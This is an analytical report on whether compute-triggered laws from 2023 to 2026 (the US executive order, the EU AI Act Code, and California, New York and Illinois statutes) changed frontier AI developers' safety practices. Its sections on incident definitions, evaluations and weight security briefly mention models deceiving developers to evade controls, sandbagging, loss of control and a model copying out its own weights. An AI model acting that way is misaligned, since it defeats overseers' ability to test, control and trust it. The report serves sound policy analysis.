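# Whether compute-triggered legal duties changed frontier AI developers' safety practice, 2023 to 2026

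## The laws, their compute thresholds and the voluntary frameworks that came first

A compute-triggered duty is a legal obligation that applies to an artificial intelligence (AI) developer once the computation used to train one of its models passes a threshold set in law. President Joe Biden created the first such duty in the United States when he signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois followed. The duties apply to a small group of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They mostly concern severe harms: help with building biological or chemical weapons, major cyberattacks, and developers losing control of their models.

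Before any of these laws took effect, some of the largest developers had begun to publish voluntary safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests its models for and what it does when it finds them. These earlier frameworks make the effect of the laws hard to isolate. A company that tested a new model for weapons knowledge in 2026 and published the results may have done so because California required it, or because it had been doing so since 2023. A law can give an existing activity a legal name without changing it (relabelled practice), make an existing activity binding, dated or checkable (formalised practice), or cause a developer to do something it did not do before (new practice).

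### Measuring training compute

Training a language model means running text through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. The text is split into tokens, chunks about the length of a short word. Each arithmetic step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of these operations is the model's training compute.

Developers often keep that sum to themselves, so outsiders estimate it. The usual rule of thumb is:

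training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much, so four more. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. For those, only the parameters in use count.)

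Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 15 × 10^12 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nine times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 10% below the 10^26 threshold in the American executive order and the state laws. The same model would reach 10^26 with 16.7 trillion tokens, about a ninth more text.

The example model could also cross the threshold without more text in its first training run. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts the original run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", so further training worth 10^25 FLOP would put the model over the threshold. California's law also adds the stages together, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. This matters more now because developers put a good deal of computation into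 reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training program rewards its successes.

The rule works well where a developer publishes both inputs. Meta reported training Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with a public database of models, lists the same figure and marks it as high-precision. For many closed models, the institute has to infer compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put the example model anywhere from about 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. That whole range is above the European threshold, but the American threshold falls within it.

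Lawmakers accept this imprecision because compute tracks capability reasonably well and a developer can know it before anyone has tested the finished model. But Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some observers worry a fixed threshold gives companies a reason to keep their training compute just below it.

### The five sets of duties

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Duties begin | First possible enforcement | Maximum penalty |
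|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (United States; signed 30 October 2023, revoked 20 January 2025) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government | 28 January 2024 | 28 January 2024 | None in the order; the Defense Production Act, its legal basis, allows a $10,000 fine or a year in prison |
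| AI Act, systemic-risk rules (European Union) | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
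| RAISE Act (New York), as amended in March 2026 | As in California | Publish a framework and model reports; report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit and whistleblower protection | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

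The executive order required companies to tell the government what they were training and how their tests had gone, but it did not restrict what they could release. President Donald Trump revoked it after less than a year of operation. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the 10^26 compute threshold in the Illinois bill back to the order.

The AI Act focuses more on what a developer does with a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks they find.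 They must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They may follow the detailed 2025 Code of Practice to show that they comply.

These obligations began in August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them, including by fines, began only in August 2026. The maximum fines are far larger than in America. They are €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

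SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, works mainly by requiring developers to publish information. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required a shutdown capability, safety protocols before training began and yearly outside audits, as the Future of Privacy Forum recounts. The two later state laws build on SB 53. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, describes all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

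The New York text illustrates the shared design, which has two tiers. A company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, it is a large frontier developer. Both must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, the public report on tests and safeguards that developers usually issue at release, satisfies this duty if it contains the required information.

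A large developer must also "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds the company uses, the measures it applies when a model reaches one, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The law lets the company decide where to set the thresholds and which tests are good enough, but the company violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about whether it does.

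Catastrophic risk has a narrow definition here. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion in damage, by one of the routes the statute lists: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The list of critical safety incidents is narrower still. It covers:

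- unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer in order to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the deception item can apply before anyone has been hurt or anything damaged.

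The fines apply to fewer companies than the duties do. In New York, the general penalties apply only when a large frontier developer fails to publish, report or follow its framework. A smaller company with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations must still report incidents, but it does not face the $1 million penalty for failing to do so. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California lets covered employees sue over retaliation.

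The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 was much harsher than the final law. It forbade companies to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. The amended text drops the ban on release. It also cuts the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million and moves enforcement to January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Descriptions written before the amendment, including Brookings's, give the old figures. The law's remaining distinctive features are the 72-hour deadline, the ownership disclosure statement, and an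 office in the state's financial regulator with the power to write further rules.

The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first of the three to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and forbids the auditor and developer from holding a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

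The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit obligations start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed text sets no separate date for transparency reports, so in 2027 large developers would have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois did not yet require. They will already have a framework, because California requires one.

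By early December 2026, SB 53 had been enforceable for eleven months and the AI Act's systemic-risk rules for four. No company could yet have broken the New York or Illinois law, so if either changed a developer's practice during 2026, it was because the developer prepared early.

### How many models cross the lines

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries and runs to mid-2025. It begins with the generation of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and Epoch estimates at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Another 22 models may exceed the threshold, but Epoch did not have enough information to decide. The list includes developers outside the United States, such as Mistral in France and ByteDance in China.

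Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, has a high-precision estimate of 4.6 × 10^26. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch AI's range for it is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so it may fall below the threshold. A later Epoch summary lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run.

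Brookings reached a different conclusion about SB 53, writing, "No current foundation models meet this threshold." It said the threshold was several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Epoch's data contradict both claims. Grok-3 had passed the threshold seven months before Newsom signed the bill, by more than the usual error in such estimates. Even GPT-4, two years older, fell short by less than a factor of five.

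Brookings also counts five to eight companies as covered, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is hard to reconcile with its other claim. It treats the $500 million revenue test as a separate way for a company to be covered, but under the statute the test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers. If no model had reached 10^26, a company could be covered only because it had started a training run of that size. The estimate may well be right, but only if several of these companies had crossed the threshold or were about to.

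Counts for late 2026 are projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated from trends in spending, hardware and the number of notable models. It projected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

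Grok 4, a model from July 2025, still led Epoch's summary, probably more because of developers' secrecy than because growth had paused. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest training run of late 2026 would use roughly 5 × 10^27 FLOP, fifty times California's threshold. The main developers are therefore very likely all above the threshold now, but outsiders cannot confirm this for each model, and the state laws don't require developers to include a compute figure in their transparency reports.

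The projections also undercount what the laws cover. Epoch counts a base model once, however many versions a developer builds on it, but New York requires a new transparency report for each "substantially modified version". Thirty models could therefore require many more than thirty reports.

### What developers had promised by mid-2024

The voluntary baseline began on 21 July 2023, when the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments covered models more powerful than any then on the market, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the reference points, and set no compute threshold.

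The companies promised to have their models red-teamed, with people inside and outside the company deliberately trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, including on biological and cyber risks. They also promised to publish a report with each significant new model, covering its capabilities, limits and safety evaluations. Their promises about incidents were vaguer. They would share information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat safeguards, and they would encourage outsiders to report flaws. The document set no deadlines and named no office to receive reports. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

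Anthropic published the first company framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on laboratory biosafety levels, and set stricter security and deployment rules for each higher level. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and to pause if its safety measures fell behind. It also promised to publish evaluation results after release where possible. For models at the third level, which it had not yet reached, it promised a process for disclosing vulnerabilities and incidents to other AI laboratories.

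OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in beta on 18 December 2023. The framework rated models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI was to test models after every doubling of effective compute. It could not release a model that still rated "high" after safeguards, or further develop one that rated "critical". It would keep a scorecard for each model and have outside parties audit it. The emergency measures were internal, consisting of safety drills and a fast track to the company's safety advisory group.

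Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024 and planned to have it in operation by early 2025. The framework defined Critical Capability Levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model that reached one of these levels could pose severe risk if it had no safeguards. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. If a model came close to a level, the company would draw up a response plan. This first version did not commit Google to publishing the results or specify when the company would involve outside authorities.

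Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and xAI, as well as the three developers that already had frameworks. Each company promised to assess its models before deployment, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Each also promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to report publicly on how it applied the framework, unless disclosure would raise risks or reveal sensitive commercial information. The commitments on incidents again went little further than sharing information and encouraging outsiders to report problems.

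Only the White House commitments and Anthropic's policy came before the executive order. OpenAI published its framework seven weeks after the order, and ten days after EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act. The companies that published later frameworks could already expect regulation, so those frameworks are imperfect evidence of what developers would have done if they had expected no law.

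The New York State Senate wrote in its findings that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but said it was acting because "not all developers" were providing consistent and sufficient information. Brookings judged that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies "already claim to follow", and noted that Anthropic, in endorsing the bill, said the requirements largely matched its own practice.

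## Which duties asked for more than developers already did

A legal duty changed a developer's practice only if the developer would have acted differently without it. Nobody can observe what OpenAI or Google would have done without the AI Act or SB 53. The usual substitute is to compare each duty with the closest commitment developers had already made and see what the law adds.

Each duty is classed here as relabelling existing practice, formalising it or requiring something new. SB 53's basic transparency report is close to relabelling, because an existing system card can satisfy it. A duty formalises practice when it adds a penalty, a deadline, a recipient or minimum content requirements to something the developer already does. A duty counts as new only when the developer had neither done what it requires nor promised to do it.

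A duty's grade can differ between companies. The duty to publish a framework formalised existing practice at Anthropic, which had published one in 2023, but it would be new for a company that had never written one.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The dates the laws took effect are poor points for a before-and-after comparison, because developers knew what was coming and had helped shape it. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, asked several AI companies for "feedback and suggestions" on the bill, and Anthropic gave his office "technical assistance", according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that the experts who wrote the Code drew on workshops with providers. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports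 that a group of EU lawmakers later complained that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft while the European Parliament was not consulted.

This contact can bias a comparison either way. If a company reads a draft law in the spring and starts a new kind of test in June, two months before the duty begins, the test looks voluntary and the comparison understates the law's effect. Legislators may also copy what companies already do and drop what companies oppose, so that practice matches the law on the first day although no company has changed anything. Anyone who reads that match as compliance overstates the law's effect.

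There is some evidence that California legislators dropped duties that companies opposed. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", in part by removing independent audits that would have started in 2030. The law also left out SB 1047's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). Audits and a short deadline were among the duties furthest from what companies already did, so the bargaining removed much of what would have been new.

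The table below shows roughly how much each surviving duty added to what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did. All three had frameworks by May 2024. The European column covers the Code of Practice because the AI Act states the duties only in general terms.

| Duty | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Publish or file a framework | Formalised | Formalised; a timetable for filing the full text is new |
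| Evaluate models | Formalised | Formalised; risk modelling and risk estimates are mostly new |
| Use outside evaluators | Relabelled | Formalised, with new minimum conditions |
| Secure model weights | Formalised | Formalised, with a new list of controls |
| Summarise risks from internal use | New | No separate duty |
| Report incidents by a deadline | New | New |
| Make no false statements about risk | Formalised | Not in the Code |
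| Give staff a protected way to report | Mostly new | Encouraged only |

### Frameworks, testing and security

SB 53 requires a large developer to "clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework and comply with it, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The nearest earlier commitment is the Seoul promise to publish a framework by February 2025. Twenty companies had made that promise by December 2025, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted only twelve published policies. For companies that already had a framework, California added a penalty for departing from it, a yearly review, and a duty to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

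The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It requires signatories to keep a "state-of-the-art" framework and to estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. At least every twelve months, they must also check whether they have followed their framework and record each failure, with the reasons. They must send the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of approving it internally. No earlier commitment had set a deadline like this for giving a regulator access. According to METR's (2026) comparison of the laws, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code, while Meta has declined and must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

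SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities, and the developer's transparency reports to summarise the assessments that the framework calls for, but it does not order any particular test. METR reads the closely similar Illinois text as implying a duty to carry out the assessments, since developers must summarise them. The nearest earlier commitments are the companies' own testing schedules, such as Anthropic's promise to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A company that skips a test its framework promises now breaks the law, although it can still rewrite the schedule.

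The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". Its appendices, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require testers to work at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as a likely criminal would, and to guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. METR found commitments to draw out a model's full capabilities in seven of the twelve company policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The policies of xAI, Magic, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none.

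The Code also went beyond most company policies by requiring signatories to model the pathways by which their AI could cause harm and to estimate how probable and severe that harm is. Companies typically only compared test scores with a capability threshold, according to Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code's drafts (*How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, AI Frontiers, 2025). For example, a company might test whether a model can help a novice make a known pathogen, but the Code also requires it to estimate how likely anyone is to do so and how many people could die. But the Code accepts a qualitative score such as "moderate", so a company could meet the estimation requirement with little extra work.

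The Code also sets a minimum list of risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. In Papadatos's judgement, no company framework covered all four comprehensively in July 2025. By December, METR listed manipulation as a covered threat for only two companies, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA.

California and EU law differ most on outside evaluation. SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but the developer may lawfully report that none were, unless its own framework promises otherwise. The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 had already promised outside red-teaming, and OpenAI's first framework had promised outside audits. A developer that already described such work in its system cards did not have to disclose anything more to meet this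 duty.

Outside testing was an existing practice, but the Code's conditions for it were mostly new. Under the Code, "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" must test a model unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody suitable. The company must give them adequate time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days in most cases, and suitable access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Time and access matter because an evaluator with three days and a heavily guarded model may find very little.

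Securing model weights had more precedent in developers' own policies than almost any other duty. Anthropic's 2023 policy already tied stricter security to more dangerous capabilities, and METR found weight-security measures in eleven of the twelve policies. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" and holds the company to what it describes.

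The Code requires a company to name the attackers it intends to stop. These must include "non-state external threats" and insiders, a category that covers a model copying out its own weights. The Future of Life Institute copy of the Code defines non-state external threats as the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure, but no initial access to the company. The controls include a register of every device that stores the weights and a review, at least every six months, of who has access to them. Signatories may substitute other controls that achieve the same goals. Models less capable than one that anyone can download are exempt.

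### Reports to the state and statements to the public

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models, by default every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. Internal use matters because a developer can use a model on its own code and research long before release, when a model that evades oversight could already do serious damage.

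No developer had previously committed to regular reports of this kind. The duty covers "any" assessment, so a company that makes none has nothing to summarise, but its framework must still describe how it assesses and manages these risks. Papadatos points out in AI Frontiers that the EU's AI Act covers only models placed on the EU market, which leaves out models that a company keeps for its own research. Under the Code, a company discloses how it has used a model to develop other models, but only in the report it files when that model goes on sale.

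Incident deadlines were also new. The White House and Seoul commitments mentioned sharing information but set no deadline and designated no office to receive it. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Code sets the deadline by type of harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. How often these deadlines apply depends on what counts as an incident, which California defines narrowly.

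Anthropic endorsed SB 53 as a law that "would formalize practices" already in use, and its list of the law's requirements included the incident reports and the internal-use summaries. Anthropic may well have been assessing internal risks and tracking incidents before the law, but no developer had filed these reports with California. The Office of Emergency Services had no channel to receive them until SB 53 required it to create one.

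SB 53 also forbids developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. The nearest earlier commitment, quoted in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, was to "provide public transparency" on how companies carried out their promises. The duty to be honest largely existed already, since general consumer-protection law prohibited deceptive commercial claims, but SB 53 turned a loose promise of openness into a specific rule, with a penalty of up to $1 million for large developers.

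### Whistleblowers

California's Labor Code already protected employees who reported suspected lawbreaking to the government or to a superior. SB 53 widened this protection in part by making it illegal for a company to ignore its own framework or hide a critical safety incident, so employees who report either are now protected. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that this protection covers every employee.

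A smaller group, "covered employees", may also report dangers that break no law. These are staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They are protected if they reasonably believe the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. If a covered employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

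CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the Seoul commitments included no whistleblower protection. Anthropic had a partial precedent, because its 2024 policy promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. By contrast, former OpenAI employee William Saunders told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that staff leaving the company risked losing all their equity unless they agreed not to criticise it, as the San Francisco Public Press recounts. OpenAI had said in May 2024, after press coverage, that it would not enforce those terms, so publicity ended that practice before SB 53 existed. The law does stop any frontier developer from bringing back contracts that block covered employees from making protected reports. The Code mentions non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture.

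Critics object mainly that California's whistleblower rules are too narrow. Early drafts protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers, but amendments in the first week of September 2025 limited protection to covered employees. The San Francisco Public Press, which traced the changes, concluded that the law protects whistleblowers only after harm has occurred, unless they predict a catastrophe.

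That reading is narrower than the statute. The list of critical safety incidents, most of which require harm, determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. Covered employees may report a danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as foreseeable, so the harm need not have happened yet. They may also report that a company has failed to publish a transparency report, even if no one has been injured.

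Other objections are stronger. SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors, consultants or outside auditors (Luskin 2025, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*). This matters because developers often hire contractors to red-team their models. The law's threshold for a catastrophic risk is also far higher than in other whistleblower laws. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, whereas New York protects reports of significant harm to a single person. California can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation, although the employee can also sue for damages.

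It isn't clear who counts as a covered employee under the whistleblower chapter. The chapter treats a theft of model weights that causes loss of property as a critical safety incident, so a broad reading would cover everyone who works on information security. A narrow reading would cover only the staff who handle catastrophic risk. LawAI expects that a court may have to decide.

Supporters of the narrower text worried about misuse. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualified, some might use the protections unfairly against companies, which also feared for their trade secrets. *More on SB 53*, a Substack essay, argues that even the final provisions have "serious side-effects" and that California already had significant general protections. Those general protections reduce the effect of the narrower text, because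 employees outside the safety teams can still report lawbreaking. Contractors remain unprotected, as do engineers outside the covered group who see something dangerous but legal.

### How much precedent the European Code had

The broadest comparison of the Code with company documents came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined the sixteen commitments in the safety and security part of the Code's third draft. For each measure under those commitments, they searched companies' public documents, such as safety frameworks and model cards, and recorded relevant passages. They covered more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most measures, they found such passages from at least five companies.

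Stelling and colleagues did not assess whether any company would comply with the Code, and took no position on whether the measures were good. A relevant passage can fall well short of what a measure requires. It is also the company's own statement and may not describe what its staff do. Some of the precedents may also have been early responses to the AI Act itself.

CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion that same month, judging that the final Code sets a minimum standard "that goes far beyond current industry practices". It relied on reviews of company practice, which had found that hardly any company defined how much risk it would accept. Another review had found that fewer than half of the firms it examined reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. The Computer & Communications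 Industry Association, a trade group, also thought the Code demanded a great deal, and complained that the final text was overly prescriptive, according to IAPP.

Both findings can be true, because a measure can have precedent at five companies without being consistent practice across the industry. Suppose the study had covered thirteen companies and found exactly five with relevant language on each measure. The average company would then have had language on only 38% of the measures, and the five companies could have differed from one measure to the next. A company that signs the Code commits to all of it, so most signatories would have had to do more than they already did, even if every measure had a precedent somewhere.

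Stelling and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that the draft was feasible and mostly familiar, but not that it was redundant. CSET's evidence bears more directly on practice, but it describes the industry as a whole. The gap was probably smaller for the three developers with the oldest frameworks than for the companies that lowered the average.

### Who sets the standard

The most serious criticism of SB 53 is that it binds companies to standards they write themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that a company could comply while announcing that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. A company can also drop a commitment it finds inconvenient by publishing an updated policy. The group adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance, and that the law does not require a company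 to reduce a catastrophic risk even after finding one.

No clause in the statute sets a minimum level of safety for any of the topics in a framework. A company has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it, so the public may learn of a weaker rule only after the company has begun to apply it. The law may also encourage companies to make vague commitments, since precise ones are easier to break.

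Defenders answer that publicity constrains developers. Anthropic wrote that the law ensures developers cannot abandon their commitments "quietly" once models become more capable or competition intensifies. That is a fair description and compatible with the criticism, since SB 53 makes loosening a standard riskier for a developer's reputation but does not forbid it. The protection also covers only the framework a company adopts for legal purposes. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. It could probably weaken the voluntary policy without breaking its legal framework, as long as it did not mislead anyone about how it manages catastrophic risk.

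The Code leaves companies less freedom, but it too lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, justify them to the AI Office, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable by those criteria. The Code lets signatories update their frameworks if they record the reasons and notify the AI Office within five business days (Samwald and colleagues). A company could therefore still relax its tiers just before a release, though the regulator would soon know, so CSET's view that fixing the tiers in advance prevents this seems too strong. Papadatos contrasts letting companies decide how much risk is acceptable with American aviation rules, under which the regulator sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failure at less than one per billion flight hours.

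Illinois will require yearly independent audits starting in 2028. The auditor will check whether a developer wrote, published and followed its framework, as METR explains, but will not judge whether its models are safe. Independent checks would be new for most developers, although they will still write the standards that the auditors apply.

### What the texts leave open

Comparing legal duties with a company's earlier promises can mislead if the company didn't keep those promises. If a developer promised regular testing in 2023 but skipped half the tests, the law would appear only to formalise existing practice, even if it made the developer test properly for the first time. The comparison can also overstate a law's effect. If a company already had a fast internal procedure for incidents but never announced it, a legal deadline would look new but change little beyond where the report went.

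The texts also don't show which companies a duty covered. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI as a large frontier developer under SB 53 from public information, but Anthropic had already written a compliance framework for the law. Other developers may have passed the threshold without disclosing it or complied as a precaution.

The duties that look most novel are also the hardest for outsiders to check. California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and covered employees' reports from its public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised summaries of incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for covered employees' reports. The statute does not require a public summary of the internal-use filings.

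## What the US government received under the 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110 was the first trial of a compute-triggered duty, and it ended after just under fifteen months. Companies filed their reports confidentially, as they now do with California's internal-use summaries. The public evidence is mainly a few official statements, a proposed Commerce Department rule, and outside estimates of how much computation the largest models used.

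### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers to prepare American industry for national defence. Under the Act the president may require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. The Mercatus Center, a policy research centre, points out that the reach of these powers depends on the meaning of "national defense". Commerce argued in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know whether the most powerful models were reliable and secure enough for defence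 work.

The duty covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a dual-use foundation model. The order defined that term as a broadly capable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

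That definition is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, so the compute thresholds mattered more in practice. They were set at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, and were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions.

Companies had to report:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
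- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, and any safety measures connected with them;
- any very large computing cluster they owned or were acquiring, with its location and total computing power.

The duty to report computing clusters also applied to companies that trained no models. It covered clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. Real clusters run well below their maximum, but the owner of one this size could still train a covered model within weeks, so the reports gave the government some early warning.

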